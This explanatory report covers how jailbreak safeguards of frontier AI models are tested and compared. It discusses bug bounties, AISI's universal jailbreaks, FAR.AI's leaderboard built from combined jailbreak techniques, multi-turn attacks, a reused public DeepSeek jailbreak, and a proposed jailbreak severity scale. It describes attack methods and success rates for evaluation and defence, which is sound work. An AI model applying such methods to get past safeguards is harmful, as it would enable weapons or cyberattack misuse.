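AISI's researchers have broken some safeguards much faster than you would expect from these bounties. In April 2026, they found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, CNAS reports. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI later updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final fix.

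OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.5 that AISI tested a version representative of the launched model and another that refused fewer cyber requests. AISI therefore found the jailbreak before release, when OpenAI could still act on it.

GPT-5.6 seems to have had a similar problem. According to Penligent, a security vendor, the model's system card reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing before launch, some of them developed within hours. Penligent also says that OpenAI reproduced and countered the specific attacks, but that AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

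AISI had partial success against Fable 5, within hours for single questions and within days for some multi-step attacks. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of the model, because AISI's attack did not reliably complete long tasks and so did not meet Anthropic's definition. Under the majority rule, the same attack might have counted as a universal jailbreak, depending on which requests the testers used.

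Anthropic made a similar statement about its final 2026 classifiers. AISI's results do not contradict that statement either, because they concern cyberattacks, which the bounty did not cover. In addition, GPT-5.5 has OpenAI's safeguards, which Anthropic's bounties did not test.

The testers also differed in experience. AISI's team had worked on other systems and had published an automated attack method two months before the GPT-5.5 result. The six hours it needed for GPT-5.5 do not include that preparation. A newcomer to a bounty has to learn how to attack safeguards while attacking the product.

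The third system in the table is the clearest evidence that results depend on who does the testing. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it, but bounty participants did not. Both groups attacked the same system, so the difference must come from the attackers and their methods.

Safeguards also differ greatly in how long they withstand attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. But for certain kinds of malicious request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. If the weaker model took 15 minutes to jailbreak, the stronger one would take ten hours, and a one-hour test would find the vulnerability only in the weaker model.

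### What a run without a break can prove

Simple mathematics gives a limit on what a developer can claim after a bounty in which nobody succeeds. Suppose attackers find breaks in the bakery's assistant at a constant average rate of r per hour, and that what happens in one hour has no effect on the next. The probability of seeing no break in T hours is then

P(no break) = e^(−rT).

If r is high, a long run without a break is very unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

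e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 hours without a break, the limit is 3/3,000, or one break per 1,000 hours. After 1,700 hours, it is about one per 570 hours. The true rate could be much lower than the limit, but the test can't show that it is.

The limit depends on how well the organiser has measured T. Anthropic estimated between 3,242 and 7,417 hours for its two-month bounty, which puts the limit between about one break per 1,100 hours and one per 2,500 hours.

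Twenty-five criminals who each work a 40-hour week spend 1,000 hours between them. At a rate of one break per 1,000 hours, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one break by the end of the week. A bounty of 3,000 hours can't rule out that rate, even if all the formula's assumptions hold.

The bakery can also use the formula to plan a test. Suppose it expects a rival to spend 100 hours attacking the assistant, and wants to show that the rival has less than a 1% chance of success. The break rate must then be below about one per 10,000 hours. Showing that would take about 30,000 hours of failed attacks, which is more than 14 years of work for one full-time tester. A hundred testers could do it in about seven and a half weeks, if they were all as capable as the rival.

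By the same reasoning, the difference between Anthropic's early results is little evidence of which system was stronger. The two-month bounty produced no universal jailbreak in at least 3,000 hours, and the public challenge produced one in about 3,700. If both systems were equally hard to break and attackers found one universal jailbreak in the combined 6,700 hours, it would turn up in the challenge 55% of the time.

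One break in T hours raises the 95% upper limit from 3/T to about 4.7/T, so the challenge's result is consistent with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 780 hours. A developer can still report a useful limit after a break, which is better than leaving the break out of the count.

### Why the break rate isn't constant

The formula counts every hour of attack equally. Real attackers differ in skill, learn as they go, borrow each other's methods and respond to financial incentives, and any of these can make 3/T misleading.

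The attackers' skill matters most in an open attack effort. In the public challenge, 13,960 people tried the system, 339 passed at least one level and four passed all eight. Anthropic's figure of 3,700 hours includes only the time spent by those 339. All the participants together spent more than 10,000 hours, and a developer who used that total could claim a limit nearly three times as good, even though the people who passed a level had spent no more time.

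Suppose the bakery recruits 100 testers for 30 hours each and nobody gets a recipe. The formula gives a limit of one break per 1,000 hours. But if only two of the testers had the skill to break the assistant, the other testers' 2,940 hours are mainly evidence that beginners struggle to break it. The limit for skilled attackers must be calculated from the two skilled testers' 60 hours, which gives one break per 20 hours.

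Attackers also improve with practice. All four full passes in the public challenge came on the last two days, which would happen less than 1% of the time if full passes were equally likely on each day. This late cluster is not surprising, because participants had to work through the levels in order and prizes were introduced only on the third day. But if Anthropic had stopped after five days, it would have had about 2,600 hours without a full pass, assuming hours were spread evenly over the week, and an upper limit of one full pass per 880 hours. On the last two days, participants achieved about one per 260 hours, more than three times that limit.

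A developer therefore learns more from long attempts by one person than from many short ones. The 183 active participants in the original bounty spent an average of 16 hours each if the total was 3,000 hours, or 26 if it was 4,720. In the later bounties, the people who found universal jailbreaks in the oldest system needed 27 hours on average, and the one serious jailbreak of the final system took 30 hours. The systems differed and averages hide a few very persistent people, but many of the original participants may have stopped before putting in as many hours as successful attackers later needed.

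Shared methods can distort the limit in either direction. If everyone begins with the same well-known tricks, the hundredth person to try them adds hours but hardly any information. When one attacker publishes a working method, the time others need can fall from weeks to minutes. Confidentiality terms often forbid bounty participants from sharing their methods, while criminals can build on one another's work, so a bounty may miss attacks that require several people's ideas.

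Pay determines who takes part and what they look for. Sharma and colleagues note that participants were paid once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had less reason to look for stronger attacks. Cunningham and colleagues later raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks, cut those for attacks that answered fewer questions, and added a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer.

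Another problem with large claims of robustness is that, unless the prize rises too, experts have less reason to attack a safeguard as it gets stronger, and more of the hours come from people who enjoy the puzzle or are still learning. If a system yields one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, a top prize of $15,000 averages $15 an hour, and one of $35,000 averages $35. Many skilled security professionals can earn more elsewhere without the risk of ending up with nothing. In the original bounty, Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all, or between $20 and $32 per estimated hour.

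A spy agency or a well-funded gang would not make the same calculation. A developer can learn about such attackers by paying experts a fixed rate, whether or not their attacks succeed.

### Four ways to decide when to stop

An organiser can close the effort on a set date, after a set number of hours, or after a long enough time without a serious finding. The organiser can also keep it open indefinitely.

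| Stopping rule | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | Seven days, as in Anthropic's public challenge | Everyone can plan around the end date | It may close just as attackers make progress |
| Effort target | 3,000 skilled hours on one version | It leads directly to a limit on the break rate | Hours are hard to measure and easy to pad |
| Time since the last serious find | 1,000 hours without a new one | It keeps going while attackers are succeeding | A weak system can eventually pass by luck |
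| Permanent programme | Anthropic's current bounty | It can catch methods invented after launch | There is no finishing point, and the system keeps changing |

Fixed windows suit a launch schedule. Anthropic (2025) ran an invitation-only bounty on unreleased classifiers, with rewards of up to $25,000, and closed it on 18 May. Four days later, it was moving the participants to a new programme covering Claude Opus 4. A fixed window gives a clear result by a known date, but it doesn't measure how hard people tried. An organiser could reduce the risk of closing too early by promising at the start to extend the window if anyone finds a serious jailbreak in its final third.

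An effort target establishes how hard people tried, as long as the organiser counts their effort honestly. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from accounts that had more than 5% of their queries blocked, because some participants might have been using the programme for something other than attacking the safeguard. Without a filter like this, a participant who used the free access to write essays would make the safeguard look stronger than it is. The organiser should also set separate targets for experts and for everyone else, so that beginners' effort doesn't count towards the experts' target.

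Changes to how a programme is run can also make each hour more productive. Cunningham and colleagues gave participants sample questions and the grading rules, and found that the quality of submissions improved. They also replaced credits with free access to the guarded model, which reduced participants' administrative work. Changes like these make two programmes of equal length hard to compare, so the report should mention them.

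The advantage of waiting for a period without serious finds is that the length of the effort depends on what attackers achieve. If the bakery's testers get a recipe in hour 900, the bakery fixes the flaw and restarts the count. This rule would have kept Anthropic's public challenge open well beyond its seventh day.

But a patient developer can pass this test with a weak system. Suppose that attackers find a new hole every 300 hours on average and that each fix closes only the hole they reported. The chance that any particular 1,000 hours will pass without a find is less than 4%. If the bakery keeps patching and waiting, though, it will complete such a stretch after about 8,100 hours and 27 finds on average. It could then truthfully announce that nobody had broken the assistant in the last 1,000 hours. The announcement should also include the 27 earlier finds, because they are a better guide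 to how often attackers will break the assistant in the future.

Permanent programmes address the methods that attackers invent after a product's launch. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) accepts applications all year and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that obtains detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Participants get free access to a version with the model and classifiers of Anthropic's latest release and can report a jailbreak at any time. Anthropic also uses the programme to test whether its monitoring detects attacks.

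Because participants always attack the latest release, the total hours are spread across several versions and overstate how long any one of them was tested. Participants may also lose interest after a few months, so a year without reports could mean either that the safeguard is strong or that nobody was still attacking it. The organiser can show which by publishing, for each version, the number of active participants and the hours they spent.

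The four rules work better together than alone. Before launch, the bakery could require 3,000 hours of skilled attack on one version and continue until 1,000 of those hours had passed without a serious finding. After launch, it could keep a permanent bounty open and repeat part of the earlier test whenever it makes a major change. Customers would have a dated result for the version they bought, and the bakery would still hear about new attack methods.

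### Choosing a minimum

When Anthropic announced the public challenge and the bounty that closed in May 2025, it gave the end dates but didn't explain why it chose them. A minimum length needs a reason, because two months of casual attempts can be worth less than a week of expert work.

One option is to base the length of an attack effort on computing power. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence does not offer cryptographic-style security if ordinary hardware, such as a cluster of graphics chips running for 24 hours, can overcome it. By this standard, an automated attack that stops after an hour is too short to support a strong claim. The standard does not cover how long human attackers should try, although they were more successful than automated attacks in the same study.

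The length of an attack effort can also be based on how long earlier attackers needed. When one classifier read the question and the answer together, the only universal jailbreak took 100 hours to find. A developer who claims that a new system is harder to break than that one should let several skilled teams spend more than 100 hours each on it. Ten teams spending ten hours each would not be enough, because none of them would have worked as long as the attacker who succeeded.

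The developer's own promises provide a third basis for setting a minimum length. For example, Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's cyber safeguards would last several days. To check that estimate, experts would have to attack the safeguards continuously for at least that long, with no changes to the safeguards during the test. AISI's testing came close to this but was unfinished at launch. A minimum length would have been useful only if Anthropic had been prepared to delay the launch until the experts had finished.

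## Comparing models under the same attacks

A developer that attacks only its own product can show that its safeguards have improved, but customers can't tell from those results whether a competitor's safeguards are better. A criminal can choose from the same models as customers and try one after another. To compare models fairly, a tester has to attack each one with the same techniques and requests, and judge success by the same rule.

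In July 2026, FAR.AI compared four leading models under the same attacks. It found universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58, and for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $278. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if any exist, would cost more than $14,000. The results are more informative about the two models that failed, since the other two may have jailbreaks that FAR.AI didn't find.

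### How the test worked

According to the technical report for the *AI Security Leaderboard*, the researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500 from techniques that tend to work well together.

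The researchers used a language model to help write 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that outside specialists reviewed, and the rest are simpler requests with an obvious harmful purpose. As a baseline, the researchers sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Fable 5 answered none of the 360, Gemini and Sol answered one each, and Grok answered 15.

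Trying every attack on every goal for the four models would have taken 2.16 million requests. FAR.AI instead used a three-stage funnel and judged each attack separately for each model and domain.

| Stage | Goals per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

The first stage needed only 240,000 requests to remove most of the weak attacks. It would rarely remove a strong one, since an attack that works on three-quarters of requests has about a 3% chance of failing on more than four of the eight goals.

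FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it passes the third stage, which requires success on at least 75% of a domain's goals. This threshold falls between the majority rule that Cunningham and colleagues use and the stricter rule used in Anthropic's 2025 contests.

The automatic grader tends to miss real jailbreaks, especially in biology, and this matters more with a threshold this high. If it missed a third of each biology attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score only 67% and would not count as universal. The errors cannot be that evenly spread, because FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence in biology than in cybersecurity.

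### What the attacks achieved

The table counts a jailbreak if it was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 on average |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 on average |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,200 |

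The red-teamer's experience made a large difference. Against Grok, 77% of the expert attacks were universal in some domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. A skilled attacker would probably need only a few tries on either model, so the cost of random search overstates what they would spend.

Testers found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini, most likely because their developers filter biology requests more heavily. In the baseline test, the two systems rejected between 81% and 100% of biology requests before the model wrote anything, but no more than 39% in any other domain. SpaceXAI and Google evidently know how to run such filters, so the weaker filtering elsewhere seems to reflect their priorities.

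Fable 5's system rejected every baseline request in all five domains at this early point. This is a good result for the product, but it doesn't show how well the model itself would refuse if an attack got past the filters.

A newer version is not always safer. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten biology jailbreaks that the expert attacks had found in Grok 4.3, but it had a similar or greater number in each of the other domains.

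### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

The figures of $58 and $278 are the amount spent on testing each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on random attacks against Grok and $5,000 on those against Gemini.

An attacker, though, needs only one jailbreak, and a simple average counts ten slight variations of one idea as ten discoveries. The *AI Security Leaderboard* report therefore estimates the cost in a second way in an appendix. A hypothetical attacker tries the candidate attacks in random order, each on eight requests. If an attack succeeds on at least half of them, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, and stops at the first attack that proves reliable. A test of 103 requests can distinguish, with reasonable confidence, an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%.

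Leaving out a discount for borderline attacks, the formula is

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × duplicate factor.

Suppose the bakery's tester has 1,000 candidate attacks and pays 2 cents per attempt. If 5% of the candidates pass the short test, she makes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per candidate. If ten of the 1,000 would pass the long test, she must test about 100 candidates to find one. Before any correction for duplicates, finding one costs her $0.02 × 12.75 × 100 = $25.50.

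To correct for duplicates, FAR.AI measures how much any two attacks overlap. It divides the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either, ignoring techniques common to all the candidates. Two attacks that each combine three techniques and share two of them have an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5. If every pair among the tester's ten successful attacks overlaps by 0.5, the effective number of different attacks is

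10² / (10 + 90 × 0.5) = 1.8.

The 10 in the denominator comes from each of the ten attacks overlapping completely with itself, and the 90 is the number of pairings between different attacks, counted in both directions. The duplicate factor is 10/1.8, or 5.5, which raises her estimated cost to about $140. The factor would be 1 if all ten attacks were completely different and 10 if they were identical. At 10, the cost would be $255, the same as if only one attack in the pool had worked.

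This correction is debatable as an estimate of spending, because someone who drew attacks at random from the tester's pool would find one of the ten just as quickly if they were all different. The duplicate factor is more useful to the bakery, since ten versions of one trick may need only one fix.

By the corrected method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. When FAR.AI varied its assumptions, the models stayed in the same order, but the dollar amounts changed a lot. For example, Gemini's median cost rises from $393 to about $3,300 if the attacker skips the short test.

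The order of the domains is less stable. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI calls cybersecurity Grok's weakest domain, based on a simple average of $24 per jailbreak. By the corrected method, the figure is $206, which makes cybersecurity the most expensive of Grok's four breakable domains. A developer deciding what to fix first should look at both numbers.

### A lower limit when nothing works

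If no attack works, the formula gives an infinite number of candidates to try, so FAR.AI uses the rule of three instead, which also gives the limit of 3/T after T hours of failed attacks. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the share of attacks that work could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 candidates on average.

If all 1,000 of the bakery tester's candidates failed the short test, the lower limit would be 0.02 × 8 × 333, or about $53. If she tried 10,000 candidates and they all failed, it would be about $530, even though the assistant would be no safer. A lower limit of this kind depends on how much testing was done as well as on how strong the safeguard is.

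FAR.AI's random sample makes it unlikely that more than 3 in 1,000 combinations work against Fable 5 or Sol, but it can't rule out a rate of 3 in 1,000. With 100 million possible combinations, that rate would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks.

FAR.AI describes the $14,200 as the least an attacker would have to spend, at 95% confidence. But the formula gives an average, so some attackers will succeed for less. If the average cost is $14,200, someone who searches at random has roughly a 10% chance of success within the first $1,420.

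The figure is also the same wherever FAR.AI found nothing, including for Grok in biology, and it doesn't change when the imagined attacker skips the short test. The formula uses each model's own prices and test results, so one would expect the limits to differ. The $14,200 is best read as a common cap. It can't be used to rank Fable 5 against Sol, or the four models against one another in biology.

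Some of this caution is missing from the publicity. The announcement claims that an attack costing $58 drew harmful information from Grok in every domain, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026), says in a subheading that Fable 5 and Sol "did not fail once", but Sol had answered one of the baseline cyber requests without a jailbreak. The hundredfold gap in the title compares an average with a lower limit. The gap between the models is still large by any method FAR.AI tried.

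### What the Minimal Standard demands

FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, alongside the results. It requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found attack built from the listed techniques can reliably yield usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can meet it with publicly described defences that several competitors already use in their products.

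A model that fails the standard is therefore vulnerable to attacks that its competitors already stop, and its developer could have prevented this with known engineering. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require AI systems to meet the standard before buying them, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

FAR.AI acknowledges that passing the standard doesn't certify that a model is safe. The standard covers only five kinds of harm and omits many jailbreaks. It leaves out every method that searches for a weakness by watching how the target responds, because those searches were too expensive to run across so many attacks and goals. An attack that works on 70% of requests doesn't count as universal, so a model could be vulnerable to hundreds of such attacks and still have none recorded against it. The leaderboard also doesn't measure false refusals.

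A pass may also mean less over time. FAR.AI gives developers an unredacted version of its report and encourages them to use automatically generated attacks to improve their safeguards. A future model could pass because its developer trained it on these 67 techniques, without being any better at resisting new ones. FAR.AI's plan to revise the standard as attacks change would help.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed even a very basic check. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report that the model refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The FAR.AI team then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on every request without changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other simple attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, succeeded 99.6% of the time.

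The old jailbreak should have been the easiest to stop, since its exact wording was public. FAR.AI avoided copying public prompts word for word when choosing techniques for the leaderboard, because it expected developers to have blocked them. DeepSeek apparently had not blocked this one, and that is hard to correct now because DeepSeek publishes the model's weights and no one can patch the copies people have already downloaded.

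### GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July. Earlier that month, there were reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found several. In one, *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit Vulnerabilities*, Callahan wrote that the institute's jailbreaks let the model develop software exploits on its own.

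Penligent traces the finding to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, so OpenAI itself disclosed the jailbreaks. Penligent adds that AISI's testers had extensive grey-box access, and cautions that the finding doesn't mean every public conversation with GPT-5.6 can be jailbroken.

The two results are compatible because the tests differed in almost every respect.

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
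|---|---|---|
| Version | The product after launch | Versions before launch |
| Access | Black-box | Extensive grey-box |
| Attacks | 1,500 fixed combinations | Attacks developed by experts, some within hours |
| Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | None | Some in every round |

OpenAI's reported fixes for AISI's attacks might also have made the launched version harder to break, but the type of attack probably mattered more. FAR.AI sent each attack as one message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and graded the written answer, so it didn't test long tasks. OpenAI explains in its system card that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of turns, so a jailbreak is most dangerous if it keeps working throughout a long task.

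OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. Even at ten cents an hour, that would cost $70,000, about five times the leaderboard's lower limit. Unsurprisingly, 1,500 fixed attacks found nothing further.

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although AISI had found one in six hours. Experts have therefore successfully attacked two successive models that had perfect results on the leaderboard. A zero suggests that the developer has dealt with common attacks, but buyers would need to see adaptive tests before assuming anything more.

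Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, objected that the leaderboard results should not be read as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. He is right that the test was limited in scope. FAR.AI did not check whether Gemini's answers were accurate or how much they would have helped an attacker. But a test can find a vulnerability without being comprehensive, and his objection doesn't explain why attacks that worked on Gemini failed on two competitors.

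### How the choice of attack changes the ranking

A comparison that uses the same attacks on every model can still favour some models, because models differ in which attacks they resist. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco's threat researchers sent roughly 30,000 single messages to 15 closed models from five companies. They also held more than 1,400 conversations with the models in which the attacker could rephrase, add context and escalate.

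Single-message attacks and attacks spread over a conversation ranked the models differently. Anthropic's Claude models did best against single messages, with attack success rates in the low single digits, but the rates rose to between 11% and 16% in conversations. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single messages but had the lowest rate in conversations, about 8%. A buyer who saw only the single-message results would have ranked it well below models that did worse in conversations.

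A model's settings also affect its results. Grok 4.1 Fast had the worst result in conversations, 88%, with its reasoning mode off. Turning the mode on cut the rate by more than 40 percentage points. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 at its highest reasoning level, which usually makes a model harder to jailbreak. People who use a lower setting may therefore have weaker protection than the leaderboard suggests.

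Rankings also depend on the threat being tested. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched later. Google's Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection, with attackers compromising them less than 3% of the time within 15 attempts. Google's weak result in July involved different models and different threats, so it does not contradict this one.

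Readers can't rank models from a test that doesn't name them. In a covert test published in November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to get attack plans from consumer versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that all four refused at first and then produced a plan in under 12 hours. The GAO gave two chatbots one scenario and the other two a different one, and identified the chatbots only by letters. Its findings are still a useful warning that persistent people can get past the safeguards of all four companies, including the two whose newer models did best on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

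### Measuring the fall instead of the count

The AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, compares how safely a model behaves in ordinary use and under attack, whereas FAR.AI counts the attacks that work on most requests. MLCommons calls the difference in safety the Resilience Gap. None of the 39 models tested was as safe under attack as in ordinary use.

If a model gives safe answers to 95% of risky requests normally and 75% under attack, its gap is 20 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an example of why this gap is worth measuring. It would have scored perfectly on a test of direct requests alone, but the old public jailbreak removed all of its protection.

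Readers need a model's scores before and after the attack as well as the gap between them, because the gap alone can mislead. A model that falls from 70% to 60% has a gap of 10 points, half that of a model that falls from 95% to 75%, but it is less safe both before and after the attack.

In February 2026, MLCommons also published a method intended to make the choice of attacks easier to defend. It sorts single-message attacks by how they work and assigns each to exactly one category, so testers can show which kinds of attack they covered and two organisations can check whether they tested the same things. MLCommons stressed that the release was not a benchmark. It recommends using several versions of each attack and checking the grader separately for each category, because a grader can score well overall while consistently misjudging one type of attack.

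## Rating how serious a successful attack is

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives every universal jailbreak the same weight, and Shah reasonably objected that some are more serious than others. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain an old, patched bug does far less harm than one that gets it to sabotage a power station, even if both get past the same classifier.

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 went off the market for nearly three weeks because the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was. They had no common scale for rating it. Several organisations have now proposed scales, which have a lot in common, but a jailbreak's rating can depend almost entirely on what attackers could already do without it.

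### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The finding came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also makes its own models. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, which relays reporting by Politico and Fortune, the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon's researchers used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior officials.

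The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence available to the public |
|---|---|---|
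| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners | The system card, including AISI's partial success |
| 11 June | Jassy reportedly alerts officials | Nothing about the finding |
| 12 June | The government issues its order and Anthropic suspends both models | Anthropic's brief description of the technique |
| 13 June | Newspapers name Amazon as the source | The opinion of one outside expert who had seen Amazon's report |
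| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Conflicting descriptions of how serious the jailbreak was |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, and its test of a new classifier |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 | Nothing further |

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

CNAS summarised the government's side while the models were still offline. Within days of the launch, officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". From that description, the public could learn how far officials trusted the finder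 but not what an attacker could do with the jailbreak.

Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the order it received that afternoon gave no details of the security concern, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that in the demonstration it reviewed, Fable 5 had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models.

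The accounts leave it unclear whether Anthropic had a real chance to fix the problem first. CNAS's version implies that it did. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source said that chief executive Dario Amodei and other officials made their case to the administration after learning that the order was coming.

On 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail its earlier statement had left out. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and all of them, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak was minor and reached only the safety margin.

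That label is debatable. In its own list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, Anthropic puts exploit development among the high-risk uses, not in the safety margin. The better argument for calling the finding minor is that weaker models could do the same thing, regardless of the request's category.

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Her opinion is more credible because she had read the report, although Anthropic chose her to read it. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, but CAISI's favourable assessment was about how hard Fable 5 is to break, not how much harm this particular break could do.

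The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's reading. But most of the technical evidence came from Anthropic or someone it had chosen to consult, and the government did not publish its own assessment in response.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Soon after restoring access, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* The draft rates a jailbreak on four axes and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical).

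**Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The highest score, 4, is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a jailbroken model lists 100 vulnerabilities and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to find the three.

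**Breadth** is the number of targets or types of attack for which a technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Anthropic expects most narrow jailbreaks to be of low to moderate severity because they limit what an attacker can do. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* warns that limited jailbreaks can still be dangerous in high-risk domains. For example, a thief who wants to rob one bank needs only the flaw in that bank's software.

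**Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it. It concerns skill at prompting, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking. An attack can rate high on one and low on the other, since a prompt that anyone can paste may yield only textbook advice, while a jailbreak that takes an expert fifty careful messages may yield a new way to hack a bank.

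**Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A jailbreak receives the full score if it is published or so obvious that it is effectively public. It receives zero if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted finder has kept it secret.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a level. Anthropic describes the levels as roughly logarithmic, with each several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means five, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 5³, or 125, times as serious as a CJS-1. Adding makes sense on such a scale because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them:

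log a + log b + log c + log d = log(a × b × c × d).

On this reading, a jailbreak is several times more serious if it gives attackers several times the capability, or if several times as many attackers can obtain it.

If the scores were simply added, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new could still receive points for being broad, easy and public. Anthropic therefore stops the calculation when capability gain is zero and rates the finding CJS-0.

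For other findings, the assessor can raise the final level above the calculated one but can't lower it. For example, a narrow, unreliable jailbreak might reveal an unknown critical flaw in software that millions of companies use. The formula would give the jailbreak a low rating, but that one output could justify an emergency response. Anthropic would also allow a higher rating if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another unfixed one.

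### The same output, years apart

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the small logging program Log4j. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over servers that used Log4j, which is built into a vast amount of other software.

If someone had jailbroken a model and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have deserved a high rating, because it would have given attackers a way into computers all over the world. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today is rated CJS-0, because Log4Shell is now famous and every vulnerability scanner detects it.

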